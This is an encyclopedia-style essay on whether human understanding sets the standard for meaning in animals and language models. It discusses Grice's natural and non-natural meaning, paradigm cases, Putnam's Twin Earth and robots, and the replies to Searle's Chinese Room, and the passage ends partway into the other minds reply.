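# Whether human understanding can define meaning in non-human systems

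## What it means to ask whether a non-human system has meaning

Meaning is what a word, a picture, a signal or a thought has when it is about something. Philosophers and linguists usually explain it with a human example, such as a person who reads a sentence and understands it. For an animal, a cell or a machine, it is unclear whether the human example sets a standard that other systems have to meet or is only a convenient starting point. This question in the philosophy of language and mind is hard even to state, because "meaning" covers several things that a competent human speaker usually has all at once.

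A visitor to a game reserve who reads the word "leopard" on a warning sign knows which animal the sign is about and looks around.

Vervet monkeys give a particular call when they see a leopard. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) played recordings of such calls when no predator was there, and the monkeys ran into trees. The sound alone can therefore trigger the response, but this doesn't show whether the sound is *about* leopards. Before that experiment, according to the magazine SAPIENS, most researchers thought the calls were emotional outbursts that differed only because different predators stirred slightly different emotions.

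A language model also receives the word, but as numbers. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the steps. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an arbitrary numeric label from a vocabulary of some 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model then looks up the token's vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which training has adjusted so that tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. As the sentence passes through the model's layers, the neighbouring words keep changing that vector, so "bank" ends up with quite different vectors near "river" and near "money".

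"Meaning" can refer to different things in each case. For the visitor, it could be the sign's message, the visitor's understanding of that message, or the danger of a nearby leopard. For the monkey, the danger is obvious, but whether the other two senses apply is disputed. For the model, the word has a meaning in English regardless of how the model processes it, but no leopard threatens the model. The field "remains deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

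### Content, understanding and significance

*Content* is what a sign, state or utterance is about, or what it represents as being the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses the word for what sentences express, and notes that philosophers also speak of the content of mental states, and of the meanings of pictures and maps. Two descriptions can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in content. If the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" pick out the same creatures, yet someone can know that every animal with a heart has a heart and have no opinion about kidneys. Similarly, a vervet call that goes reliably with leopards might have the content *leopard*, *big cat*, or *get off the ground*.

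A system *understands* content if it grasps that content itself, rather than merely carrying or producing it. A printed sentence, for example, has content but doesn't understand it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a page that falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to the poet, even though no one meant to make the copy and the photocopier doesn't know who Shakespeare was.

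People can also be in roughly the photocopier's position. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a speaker, Sita, who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and passes this on without knowing whether the bat is an animal or a cricket bat. Her report plausibly has a definite content, derived from what the person she overheard meant, but Sita does not know what it is.

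*Significance* is the way something matters to a system, for good or ill. Sugar matters to a bacterium that feeds on it, even though sugar is not about anything and the bacterium need not understand any statement about sugar. Conversely, a person may understand every line of a timetable for a railway that closed decades ago and have nothing at stake in it.

Content and significance can each occur without the other two, but understanding cannot occur alone because it is always understanding *of* some content. Everyday English obscures these differences by using "mean" for all three. "Her letter meant a lot to me" describes significance, "the letter meant that she was leaving" describes content, and "the letter meant nothing to me, it was in Finnish" describes a failure of understanding.

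### Natural and non-natural meaning

The verb "means" has different senses in "smoke means fire" and "the word 'fire' means fire". The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of the difference in *Meaning* (1957), which compares spots that mean measles with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. One cannot say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because if something *naturally* means that such-and-such is the case, then it is the case. This does not hold for *non-natural* meaning, so one can say that the three rings mean the bus is full and then add that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake.

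Grice adds four more tests, all of them about how English speakers can rephrase the two sentences:

- From the rings one can move to a statement about "what was meant by" them. From the spots one cannot.
- The rings allow the conclusion that somebody, namely the conductor, meant something by them, or at any rate should have. Nobody meant anything by the spots.
- What the rings mean can go inside quotation marks: they mean "the bus is full". Spots do not mean "he has measles".
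- "The fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles" is a fair restatement of the remark about the spots. A parallel sentence about the bell, beginning with "the fact that", may be true as well, but it treats the ringing as evidence and no longer gives the meaning of the signal.

The same kind of physical thing can be a sign or a symbol. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) points out that smoke is often a sign of fire, while certain patterns of smoke become symbols for people who communicate by smoke signals. Smoke used as a symbol can convey something false, either by mistake or as a lie.

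The truth test already matters for how we describe animal calls. Seyfarth and colleagues found that infant vervets give the leopard alarm to various mammals. If the alarm has only natural meaning, it does not mean *leopard* when an infant gives it to a harmless animal, but if it has non-natural meaning, the infant has given a false alarm. Anyone who describes the infant as making a mistake therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the call has non-natural meaning.

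Grice then explained non-natural meaning through a speaker's intentions, but one can accept the truth test without accepting this far more demanding proposal. Even Grice found traffic lights an awkward case. A change to red means that traffic is to stop, yet it would be very odd to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. Grice still thought that "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions" was present.

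### What metasemantics asks

The claim that "leopard" means a certain spotted cat belongs to semantics. Why it means that, when the same sound could have meant a kind of hat, is a question for metasemantics, the study of what gives a sign or state its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with an anthropologist who studies table manners. The anthropologist can list which acts a community counts as rude, but the list won't explain how a group comes to have one set of manners and not another.

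Most of the dispute over non-human systems is metasemantic. It is easy to frame the metasemantic question around humans. The encyclopedia's version is what it is about "some person or group" that gives the symbols of their language their meanings, which is reasonable in an entry about human languages. For vervets, the question has to be about the animals' habits or the evolutionary history of the call, and for a language model it has to be about the training text, the machinery or the people who use it.

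In *Metasemantics*, a review of a collection of essays, Ball (2015) reports that the collection's editors separate the project of describing the facts on which content rests from that of saying what content *is*. Mark Greenberg, a contributor, gives an example of why this matters. Suppose that people usually possess a concept because of the inferences they draw with it, but sometimes possess one only by deferring to others. A theory of the inferences then describes one way to have a concept, but not what having one amounts to. Similarly, a correct account of how human words get their content could describe one way of getting content among several, or the only way. The distinction between the two projects does not settle which.

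### Three uses of the human case

A writer who brings in human understanding to explain meaning may be doing any of three things with it.

The human example may serve as a *defining case*, which sets the conditions anything else must meet for the word "meaning" to apply. Lederman and Mahowald cite the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. A theorist who takes the requirement of communicative intents from human conversation and applies it to monkeys and machines is using human conversation as the defining case. This does not restrict meaning to human beings, since a Martian with communicative intents would qualify.

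Human understanding may be a *starting case*, an example from which inquiry begins and which later findings may show to be untypical. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor uses vision as a model. We understand what vision is from our own case, but other animals have real vision too, however different they are from us. Nobody thinks that the mantis shrimp sees only metaphorically. Figdor is writing about psychological words in general, so one would still have to show whether "mean" works like "see".

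Or human language may be *one body of evidence among others*, with no special standing even at the outset. *A multifaceted framework to establish the presence of meaning in non-human communication* (Amphaeris, Blumstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition by Berthet and colleagues that fits this view. It equates a signal's meaning with the features of the circumstances that are present more often than chance when the signal occurs. The definition does not mention people, and it applies the same statistical test to a human word and a bird's call. It might give an odd result for the English word "leopard", which people seldom say near a leopard. Amphaeris and colleagues want a richer notion of meaning than this. They also use human examples throughout, because readers may find the intentions behind them easier to understand, but using human examples to teach does not commit them to defining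 meaning in human terms.

How theorists treat human communication affects what they conclude when another system differs from it. Suppose researchers established that vervets never intend their hearers to recognise anything. If human communication is the defining case, and such intentions are among its conditions, the finding settles that vervet calls have no meaning of the relevant kind. If human communication is a starting case, such intentions may be particular to the way humans mean things. If it is one body of evidence, the theorist must account for both the human and the vervet facts, and has no reason yet to favour either.

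*Where meaning lives* (2026) examines how ten language models encode 58 psycholinguistic features of words, layer by layer, partly to assess whether the models reflect human semantic representations. A poor match in such a study would show that a model organises words differently from people, but it would show that the model lacks meaning only if meaning were defined by the human pattern.

The main alternative to defining meaning by the human case is the *pattern criterion*, under which a system has meaning if it organises values into interpretive patterns, whether or not it resembles human understanding. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) introduces the idea and proposes asking whether models have "sign-object relations" instead of whether they have mental states.

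### What turns on the answer

Whether a system counts as meaning anything depends on the standard used. The following views of a paragraph written by a chatbot differ over what it takes to mean something, not over what chatbots write. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the paragraph is meaningless, because words need a speaker's intentions behind them and the model has none of the right kind. They grant that it will seem meaningful and that a reader can gain knowledge from it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such text can have meaning even if the machine has no beliefs or intentions. On their view, the text inherits its meaning through a causal chain from the human writing the model was trained on, much as a photocopy of a text about Shakespeare inherits its reference to him. Pock and colleagues count the model itself as an agent that means things.

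What could count as evidence also depends on the standard. If meaning requires intentions, researchers have to look for signs of them. Lederman and Mahowald think they see such signs when a model appears to invent a name for a new object and then use that name to refer to it, though this is evidence only on the view that a system has intentions when attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. If a statistical definition like the one from Berthet and colleagues is right, a large enough set of recordings would be sufficient evidence. Nunes and Antunes maintain that no one can settle whether a program understands without a definition of "understand" that supplies a test.

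A recent experiment shows why this question matters. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) tested models that both read text and draw pictures by asking them which continent the biggest land animal lives on. The models answered "Africa" and never mentioned elephants. The researchers then took a model's internal state at the word "animal" and put it in place of the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". From this altered request, the model's own image generator drew an elephant.

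A harder test used 20 words with two meanings, such as "seal", each appearing twice in a sentence, once in each sense. Three of the four models gave the right picture for both occurrences of 15 of the 20 words, and the fourth did so for 12.5 on average, far above chance. Results were much weaker when the context described an object without naming it, so that "trunk" should yield an elephant in one question and a tree in another. The best model got both pictures right for 8 of these 30 pairs.

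So the state at a word carries information about what the word stands for in that sentence. This bears more directly on content than on understanding, because a system may never use the information that a researcher can extract from it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this problem for all findings of this type. Braun and colleagues partly answer it. They trained a model to produce better pictures, then moved one of its internal states into the original model. Part of the improvement in the text answers carried over, which suggests that the model does use these states when it answers. This will not satisfy someone who requires communicative intentions, since the drawing of the elephant shows none, or someone who ties meaning to significance and asks how an elephant could matter to the machine.

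## How an example can settle what a word applies to

A theorist who watches a machine draw the right elephant and still denies that it understands the word may be relying on a human example of understanding. The argument for treating that example as a defining case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We learn the words "means" and "understands" from human examples, such as a child who follows a story.
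2. Those examples fix what the words apply to.
3. So anything that is unlike the examples in the relevant way does not mean or understand anything.

The claim about learning is only roughly true. Children also hear that the dog understands "sit" and that a red light means stop, so the examples are not all human. Learning a word also doesn't always take real examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* points out that people can learn what miracles are from myths, whether or not a miracle has ever happened.

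The conclusion also goes further than the premises. A cod is an example of a fish, but this alone doesn't show that a whale is not one. An example can rule things out only if we also know how other things have to match it.

For more than a century, a piece of platinum alloy near Paris, the International Prototype of the Kilogram, defined the kilogram. Anything that weighed the same as the prototype weighed a kilogram, and nothing else did. This worked because everyone knew that only its weight counted, not its shape or shine, and because people had scales. Metrologists retired the prototype in 2019 and now define the kilogram by a physical constant. Nobody has ever specified which features of an example count when applying the word "understands".

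Philosophers have given at least four accounts of how examples can fix what a word applies to without instructions, and the accounts disagree even about simple words. If we teach the word "fish" using a cod, a herring and a mackerel, does it also apply to a whale? In a passage of *Moby-Dick* that David Chalmers discusses in *Verbal Disputes*, the narrator, Ishmael, calls the whale a fish while listing the lungs and warm blood that set it apart from other fish.

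### Paradigm cases

A paradigm case is a model example, the sort of thing people mean when they say "if that's not a fish, I don't know what is". In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers used such cases against sceptics who denied that some familiar thing exists. Antony Flew's best-known target was the denial of free will. In the mature form of his argument, Flew starts from the fact that some men marry the women they love without threats or pressure. He then says that these are paradigm cases of acting freely, and concludes that people sometimes act freely.

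A parallel argument works quite well against someone who thinks that nobody ever understands anything. People read warning signs and look around for leopards, and if that isn't understanding, nothing is. But the argument has no bearing on whether vervets or language models understand anything, because it only shows that the word "understanding" applies to standard examples like this one.

To decide whether the whale is a fish, we need a further principle, which Norman Malcolm put as "ordinary language is correct language". Suppose two people see an animal clearly and agree on all its characteristics. One admits that everyone calls such an animal a fox but insists that the correct word is "wolf". Malcolm thought this absurd. If nobody is mistaken about the facts, the correct name for a thing is whatever people ordinarily call it. Ishmael knows that the whale has lungs and warm blood, so if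 the whole crew knows this too and still calls it a fish, it is a fish in the crew's English.

If English speakers came to say that chatbots understand, while knowing how chatbots work, they would be right by Malcolm's principle. This is awkward for anyone who wants a fixed human standard.

The argument lost favour for other reasons. In a 2012 introduction to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Ian Hacking parodied it as saying that we learned "free will" from examples, the examples exist, and so free will exists. The parody is fair to Flew's early papers, where he treated the teaching of the expression as proof that real cases occur. But teachers can use imaginary cases, and Flew later made the existence of the cases a separate factual premise.

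A harder problem is that speakers can make false assumptions about real cases. A superstitious society may teach "miracle" by pointing to a leader's sudden recovery from a grave illness. The recovery happened, but the speakers assumed that a spirit caused it, and if none did, it was not a miracle. Similarly, speakers who say that someone understands a sign might be assuming some inner process that never takes place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably replies that a critic who reads such an assumption into an ordinary word needs evidence that speakers make it. It finds nothing intrinsically fallacious in the argument from examples and recommends judging each use separately.

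### Pointing

An *ostensive definition* explains a word by pointing to an example. In the *Blue Book*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who points to a pencil and says "this is tove". A learner could take "tove" to mean *pencil*, *round*, *wooden*, *hard* or *one*. If someone points to the slab and says "fish", a learner could take the word to mean *food*, *animal that lives in the sea* or *cold-blooded animal with fins*. The second meaning includes whales and the third doesn't, but the speaker would point in the same way for either.

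Pointing still often succeeds, because the learner usually knows what sort of word to expect. "This colour is called sepia" leaves little room for error, but a learner who understands it already has a good deal of language. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, takes it to be a central theme of Wittgenstein's later work that naming presupposes too much linguistic ability to be the foundation of that ability.

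A teacher can also check how the learner took the word. In Wittgenstein's example, a person who has just seen their first banjo has to pick one from a group of objects. If they pick some other stringed instrument, they took "banjo" to mean any stringed instrument.

This check is much weaker for "understands". Among people, answering sensibly, intending something by one's words, having experiences and having a human brain nearly always go together. One learner might connect "understands" with sensible answers and another with inner experience, and both would apply it to the same people for years without anyone noticing the difference. They would disagree only when they met a vervet or a machine, the cases we hoped the human examples would help us judge.

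### Samples of a hidden kind

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that for some words, such as "gold" and "water", the nature of a sample settles what the word applies to when pointing alone does not. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam considers a speaker who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The speaker presupposes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of the stuff that other people call water. If it does, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the liquid in the glass. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the definition.

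Putnam calls "same liquid" a theoretical relation, because it may take any amount of scientific research to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, and later research can always reverse the answer. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes are full of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that the English word "water" already applied only to H2O, so an English speaker who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

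On this account, the sample's typical features do not define the word. Putnam argued in *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970) that a green lemon is still a lemon and a three-legged tiger is still a tiger.

If "fish" works like "water", it applies to whatever is the same kind of animal as the three on the slab. The whale is a mammal, so Ishmael is wrong to call it a fish, even if everyone on board agrees with him. Malcolm's principle led to the opposite conclusion.

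However, this account depends heavily on what "same kind" means. Biologists now prefer groups that consist of a common ancestor and all its descendants. The smallest such group that contains the cod, the herring and the mackerel leaves out the whale, but it also leaves out eels and sharks. If we add a shark, the smallest such group contains every vertebrate with a jaw, including whales and humans. Putnam himself thought that what counts as a natural kind depends on our interests. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, found the whole philosophical tradition about such kinds "in disarray", with many incompatible views.

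Kripke also required most of the initial sample to belong to a single kind, according to *Externalism without Essentialism*. If about half the initial sample of gold had been one substance and half another, people might have said that there were two kinds of gold, or stopped using the word.

This condition matters a lot for "meaning". A visitor who reads the leopard sign understands what it says and is also in danger, and these are different things. If our sample of meaning mixes several kinds, we should expect to split the word into several senses rather than discover one hidden nature.

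If "understands" worked like "water", human understanding would be a starting case, much as human vision is for Figdor. Other systems would have to share whatever turns out to make human understanding what it is, which we may not yet know. They would not have to resemble it on the surface.

### Family resemblance and prototypes

Wittgenstein also doubted that everything under one word must have something in common. His best-known example is games. Not all games have winners, some need skill while others need only luck, and patience has a single player. Wittgenstein compared their overlapping similarities to those among members of a family, some of whom may share a nose and others a way of walking.

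Psychologists who study concepts have found that some members of a category come to mind first when people think of examples, and that people classify these members faster than others. They call these members *prototypes*.

The whale resembles the cod in its shape and habitat, but differs from it in breathing air, in its blood and in how it raises its young. On this account it is a borderline fish, and there may be no more definite answer. So the whale is a fish, not a fish, or a fish to some degree, depending on which account we apply to the same slab.

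An untypical member of a category can still be a full member, though, as a penguin is of the category of birds. Even if human understanding is the prototype, a vervet's understanding could be untypical and still real.

Family resemblances may be too easy to find. Hacking remarks in the introduction to Kuhn's book that natural resemblances exist within almost any group of items. Kuhn's answer for science was that students learn which resemblances count by working through the problems at the ends of textbook chapters. No comparable set of exercises with agreed answers exists for deciding whether a monkey's call is enough like a word.

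### What the human case is a sample of

All four accounts leave open which feature of the visitor at the game reserve matters. If the visitor is an example of a creature with something at stake, the vervet matches easily and the language model probably does not. If the visitor is an example of someone who can use the word "leopard" fluently in English sentences, the model matches far better than the vervet. If the relevant feature is intending a hearer to recognise something, it is disputed whether either matches. John Searle's Chinese Room argument also needs an answer to this question, because it relies on clear cases of understanding, and we can recognise a clear case without knowing what makes it one.

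Wittgenstein gives a reason to doubt that we could find the answer by reflecting on our own understanding. A person sent to fetch a red flower might carry a chart that pairs colour words with coloured squares, run a finger from "red" to the red square, and then look for a match. The square replaces a mental image of red, yet nobody thinks a painted square could bring a word to life. This casts doubt on the idea that written words are dead marks until something in the mind, such as an image, brings them to life. Wittgenstein suggests that if anything is the life of a sign, it is the sign's use.

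Anyone who accepts this will treat the visitor as an example of someone who uses a sign in a certain way. That narrows the choice, but we still have to decide how much of the surrounding human life counts as part of that use.

### Deciding instead of discovering

Perhaps nothing in our words or in the world settles which feature matters. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) argued for a view like this about consciousness, eleven years before *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He imagines a robot called Oscar, which obeys the same psychological laws as a human being but is made of different materials. He asks whether Oscar really sees red when it is in the state that plays the role of seeing red.

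Putnam finds no good argument for either answer. Some people object that robots are artefacts whose designers chose their behaviour in advance. Putnam replies that we might one day discover the same about ourselves, and that we would hardly conclude we had never been conscious.

Paul Ziff had suggested another objection, that only living things can be conscious and that whether something is alive depends on its structure. If a flower in the garden turned out to be full of gears, we would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this view, an android made of soft, protoplasm-like stuff could count as conscious, while a robot with the same psychology in hardware could not. Putnam doubts that the meaning of the English word "alive" commits us to this distinction.

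Putnam then supposes that robots like Oscar build their own robots, which he writes as ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows everything about the physics and psychology of a ROBOT and still wonders whether it is conscious. To us, the philosopher seems to have nothing left to find out. Putnam thinks that we are in the philosopher's position with respect to Oscar, and that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". In his view, we have to choose whether to treat such robots as members of our linguistic community, and until we do, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false.

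The same philosopher also held that speakers in 1750 could be wrong about water in ways they couldn't detect. The two views are compatible, because chemists in 1750 had yet to discover the facts about H2O, whereas the Oscar story assumes that all the physical and psychological facts are known. Vervets and language models are more like water in 1750, because we are far from a complete psychology of either. Further discoveries may therefore settle much of the disagreement about them.

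Putnam would prefer to extend the word "conscious" to robots like Oscar, since discriminating by the softness or hardness of body parts seems as silly to him as discriminating by skin colour. This argument is persuasive for Oscar, whose psychology is exactly like ours, but much less so for a language model, because someone who denies that the model understands may be judging by how it works rather than what it is made of.

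*Mere Robots and Others*, a comment printed with Putnam's paper, objects that he is "too ready to give robots the vote". It concedes that we might "helplessly" accept a robot that talked incessantly, which suggests that joining a linguistic community may not be something anyone decides. *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds* objects instead that Putnam's generosity makes the category of conscious things too broad to be meaningful.

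If we do decide, we are giving a *stipulative definition*, which assigns a word a meaning for some purpose. Such a definition can be useful or useless, but not false. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) imagines a real C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, whose reports reliably match what it detects. We would take its words seriously because ignoring them would seriously harm us. Some philosophers may still hesitate to say that a robot without sensations could mean what it said. The essay allows that anyone may define "means what it says" as requiring feeling.

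The philosopher would be wrong to then present the claim that C-3PO's reports are meaningless as a discovery about robots. The claim follows trivially from the stipulated sense of the word, and nobody has shown that it is true in the ordinary sense.

### Testing for a dispute about words

Chalmers has a method for separating disagreements about words from other disagreements. A dispute is verbal, roughly, if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. The classic case comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. James settles the dispute by distinguishing two meanings of "go round". The man does go round the squirrel if this means passing to its north, east, south and west, but he doesn't if it means passing in front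 of it, beside it and behind it.

When clear definitions are hard to find, Chalmers recommends barring the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still state part of their disagreement. For questions of the form "What is X?", each party can use its own new term in place of X. Chalmers considers such questions especially prone to verbal disputes, and he lists "What is meaning?" among them.

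We can try this on the chatbot's paragraph, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider meaningless and Lederman and Mahowald do not. Let *meaning-1* be the content words get from their producer's intentions, and *meaning-2* the content they inherit through a causal chain from earlier writing. This resolves some of the disagreement, because a paragraph could lack meaning-1 and have meaning-2.

The two remaining disagreements are over whether language models have the right kind of intentions and whether meaning-2 exists, that is, whether a causal chain can make a word be about Shakespeare when its producer intends nothing by it.

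The disagreement about causal chains may also be verbal, which we could try to test by barring the word "about". But Chalmers allows that some words may express concepts so basic that people with a real disagreement couldn't state it without them. If a language's only moral word were "good", for example, barring it would keep people from stating their moral disputes without showing that those disputes were merely verbal. He thinks such words are rare. If "about" is one of them, the method can't tell us whether this part of the dispute is verbal.

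So the dispute over chatbots is at most partly verbal. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a philosophical dispute merely verbal seems to imply that we should declare it over. It would be premature to do that with the dispute over chatbots.

### What would make one decision better than another

Suppose that part of the question does come down to a choice. Stipulations can't be false, but some are much better than others.

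Putnam's reply about artefacts suggests one way to test a proposed condition for understanding, which is to ask whether we would stop applying the word to ourselves if we turned out not to meet it. If understanding required having no designer, then learning that we had one would show that no human had ever understood a sentence. Hardly anyone would accept that, so having no designer is a bad condition to impose on machines.

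A word's boundary is also more useful when it follows a difference that explains other things. A naturalist who groups the whale with mammals can predict that it suckles its young. Ishmael's grouping of the whale with fish tells a whaler roughly where to look, but it supports fewer predictions about the animal. By the same standard, a scientist would do better to tie "understands" to something that predicts whether a system can handle a rephrased question than to carbon chemistry. The word must also exclude some systems, or applying it to one will tell us nothing about that system.

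We can often use several words instead of deciding whether a single one applies. For example, if a vervet call has significance and perhaps content, we can say so without deciding whether it has "meaning".

This does not always work, because some words still have consequences after a philosopher has separated their senses with subscripts. Chalmers gives "torture" and "marriage" as examples. "Understand" can be another, as when a hospital has to establish whether a patient understood a consent form. A biologist studying vervets may reasonably use a different standard for understanding, as long as neither the biologist nor the hospital cites the other's verdict as a finding about their own case.

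## The Chinese Room and the appeal to clear cases of understanding

A hospital can often tell whether a patient understood a consent form without first defining understanding, because the patient clearly did or clearly didn't. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) similarly used clear cases to argue that no computer understands language merely because it runs the right program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, this argument, known as the Chinese Room, has probably been discussed more than any other in cognitive science since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed to call a computer intelligent if it could pass for a person in typed conversation.

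### The man in the room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could answer too, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the name *strong AI* for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such stories, and that its program explains how people understand them.

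Searle tests this view by imagining that he does the program's work himself. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese, so Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of it, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape alone. He follows the rules to work out which Chinese symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call his symbols answers and the rules a program.

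After a while the man follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the narrow form of the argument roughly as follows:

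1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's argument is meant to establish only that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, which is a more modest conclusion than its reputation suggests. He thinks that machines can understand, since he counts brains as machines. He also admits that he hasn't shown that programs play no part in human understanding.

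### What the English stories are for

The man would fail to understand Chinese whether or not he also read stories in English. Searle includes the English stories because the man's understanding of them is the standard that his handling of the Chinese stories fails to meet.

Searle's critics argued that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands something is sometimes a matter for decision. Searle agrees but thinks this is irrelevant. He says the word literally applies in some cases and not in others, and "these two sorts of cases are all I need for this argument". As examples, he says that he understands stories in English, French stories less well, German stories less still, and Chinese stories not at all, and that his car and his adding machine understand nothing.

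The appeal to clear cases works well as long as Searle is comparing his own grasp of English with his own grasp of Chinese. He only has to notice that he has nothing in Chinese like the understanding he has in English. He doesn't have to know what makes his grasp of English a case of understanding, just as Putnam's speaker can point to a sample of water without knowing any chemistry.

The comparison is less secure when Searle applies it to machines. He asks whether they understand in "the sense in which I understand English", and concludes that their understanding is zero. This human standard is fair against the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, because they had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings, and Searle explains that this is the sort of claim he will consider.

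But someone could hold that a machine literally understands, though not in the way people do. The only alternative to human understanding that Searle discusses is the metaphorical sense in which an automatic door "understands" instructions from its photoelectric cell, which he considers not worth arguing about. He leaves out many possible cases between the door and a person who reads English.

Searle also uses the clear negative cases to reject theories. He asserts, explicitly without argument, that any theory on which telephones and adding machines have beliefs is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that they don't. If these examples were only starting points for inquiry, they couldn't refute a theory, because a good enough theory might give us reason to revise our opinion of them. It seems safe to trust Searle about telephones, but it is riskier to be as confident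 about machines that nobody had built in 1980.

### The whole room

According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system as a whole may. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either.

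It is doubtful that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland replied that modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one couldn't solve them. Something in Searle could likewise understand Chinese even if Searle did not. Inferring from a part to the whole is just as doubtful. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese Room, imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and understands no English, and it wouldn't follow that Cole himself understands none.

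Searle has another answer that doesn't depend on this inference. He says the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

Searle and defenders of the systems reply agree on which rules the man follows and what he hands back, so their disagreement so far is over the standard for understanding rather than the facts. If someone outside asks in Chinese what a hamburger is and gets a good description, a defender of the systems reply will take this as a sign that the system knows what hamburgers are, whereas for Searle it is more manipulation of uninterpreted symbols. Words for mental and other abilities also vary in how easily we apply them to such a system. In 1948, Turing described a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions for chess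 moves and need not even know that the game is chess. It seems natural to say that the person, the instructions and the paper together play chess, but very odd to say that together they enjoy it, and "understands Chinese" falls somewhere between the two.

There is also a factual question of whether running the program creates a second mind. According to the *virtual mind reply*, it could create a mind that understands Chinese and is distinct from both Searle and the whole system, as a video game character is distinct from the console. Cole supports this by imagining that people outside the room ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be about Searle. This doesn't prove that they are about anyone, since a novelist can also invent such details for a character. But Searle wouldn't necessarily notice a second mind, so his report that he doesn't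 understand Chinese can't rule one out.

### Cameras and water pipes

The *robot reply* is to accept that a computer shut in a room doesn't understand, but propose putting it inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Its symbols would then be connected to the things they stand for.

Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. As far as he can tell, he is matching shapes as before.

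The two sides are partly talking about different things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, and that a little man in the robot's head was the wrong kind of connection. Searle's version of the story shows that the little man doesn't understand the symbols, but not that they lack content. A symbol can have content even if whatever handles it doesn't understand it, as with the photocopier and Shakespeare's name. The robot reply could therefore be right about content even if Searle is right about the man's understanding.

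That leaves a disagreement in metasemantics about whether causal connections give symbols their content. Choosing a standard for the word "understand" wouldn't settle it. Searle's thought experiment can't settle it either, because the man in the room would be equally ignorant whether or not the symbols had content.

In another variation, the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes that copies the pattern of neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's conclusion now rests on our conviction that plumbing doesn't understand anything, as well as on what the man can tell about himself. Paul and Patricia Churchland distrust such convictions. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Light is electromagnetic, but a magnet moved by hand produces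 waves of far too low a frequency to see.

### Other minds

According to the *other minds reply*, we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves equally well, we must say that it understands too.

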